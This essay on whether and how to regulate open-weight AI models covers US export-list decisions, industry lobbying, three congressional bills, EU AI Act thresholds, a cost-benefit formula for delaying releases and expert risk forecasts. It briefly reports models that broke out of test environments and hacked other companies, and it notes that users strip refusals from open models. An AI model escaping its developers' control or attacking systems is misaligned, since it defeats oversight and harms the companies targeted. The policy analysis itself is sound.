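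In June, the administration had already held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but officials wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had still not listed Chinese open-weight developers over claims that they had copied American models' abilities.

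The industry opposed a crackdown. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not. Harry Godfrey, whose association represents almost 200 start-ups, said that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Godfrey has an interest in opposing a ban because the companies he speaks for save money by using these models, but a ban would still harm them because they depend on the models.

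Congress also advanced a bill in September that would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill may serve economic or security goals, but it is a poor response to misuse, because an American model on a private laptop is as far outside anyone's control as a Chinese one, and users can strip the safeguards from either.

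On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. None of these six companies is Chinese. An auditor could question a decision to publish a model's weights but could not monitor the copies afterwards.

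### Current bills and the EU's rules

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would not ban open weights, but the power to block a release matters more for open models, because a regulator can still restrict a closed model after release.

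The bills differ in who tests models and how much approval a developer needs. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act both rely on independent organisations to check models, but the MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet federal standards, and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

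Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a response to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. That is a different problem from people misusing open models, so a rule designed for it may not address misuse well. For example, an evaluator inside a company could judge whether a model is safe behind the company's filters without testing what happens when a user removes the model's refusals.

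The Act's timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to apply. If open models kept trailing closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, they would match today's best closed models 11 to 14 months before most of the Act applied.

EU law already treats some open models more leniently. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency commitments don't apply to models under a qualifying free and open-source licence, unless the AI Act classifies them as posing "systemic risk". The copyright commitments apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security commitments apply only to models with systemic risk, whether open or closed. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* describes models with systemic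 risk as broadly the most advanced on the market.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

*training calculations ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a third of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, so falling below the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption. But the small models that people most often strip of safeguards will usually escape the safety duties.

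The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This can end access to a closed model, but it can't stop people from using existing copies of an open-weight model, only the developer from distributing more. The Act's strongest safeguards for open models are therefore its requirements before release.

### Irreversible release or measured harm

Those who want early action argue that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Those who want to wait for measured harm reply that people predicted disaster after earlier releases that turned out to be manageable, and that restrictions have definite drawbacks while the harms they are meant to prevent are uncertain. The US government's telecommunications agency took a version of this second view in 2024, when it recommended collecting evidence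 before restricting open weights.

A simple calculation shows where they disagree. Delaying a release for testing is worthwhile if

*p × s × L > B × t*

where *p* is the probability that the model would add a major harm, *s* is the chance that the delay prevents it, *L* is the size of the harm, *B* is the model's monthly benefit and *t* is the delay in months. Suppose the model would bring benefits of $100 million a month, the possible harm is $20 billion, and a six-month delay has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. The delay costs $600 million and is worthwhile if *p* is above 6 percent.

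Nobody knows *p* for a real model, and reasonable people could put it at 1 or 10 percent. A release can't be undone, which strengthens the case for delay but doesn't justify it at every value of *p*. Waiting can also cause permanent harm. For example, if a hospital suffers a break-in because it couldn't run a defensive model, ending the restriction later won't recover its data.

Waiting for measured harm before tightening controls is a problem with uncontrolled deployments because conclusive evidence might never appear, however much harm occurs. A criminal with a private copy of a model may leave no record of which model was involved. Early action is equally hard to test, since a year with little reported misuse could mean that a restriction worked or that it was never necessary. Supporters of either approach could make their position easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would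 change their minds.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Ordinary fraud and harassment would not count, even if they caused more damage in total.

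Anthropic has promised to revise its leaked AI safety bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The amount of evidence required under such a law matters most for open-weight models, because clear evidence of danger may not appear until after the weights are published, when blocking the model no longer helps.

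AI experts seem to expect governments to restrict an AI release before AI causes a disaster. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. Their median estimate was a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. They gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031, far below the 50 percent chance of a restriction by 2030. The 16 percent is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, and the survey didn't single out open models.

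If governments wait, they may end up setting controls in the aftermath of a major attack. *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article on AI and terrorism, warns that such an attack could lead to heavy-handed rules, including restrictions on distributing models. Supporters of open release therefore have their own reason to agree on modest controls before there is proof of a catastrophe.
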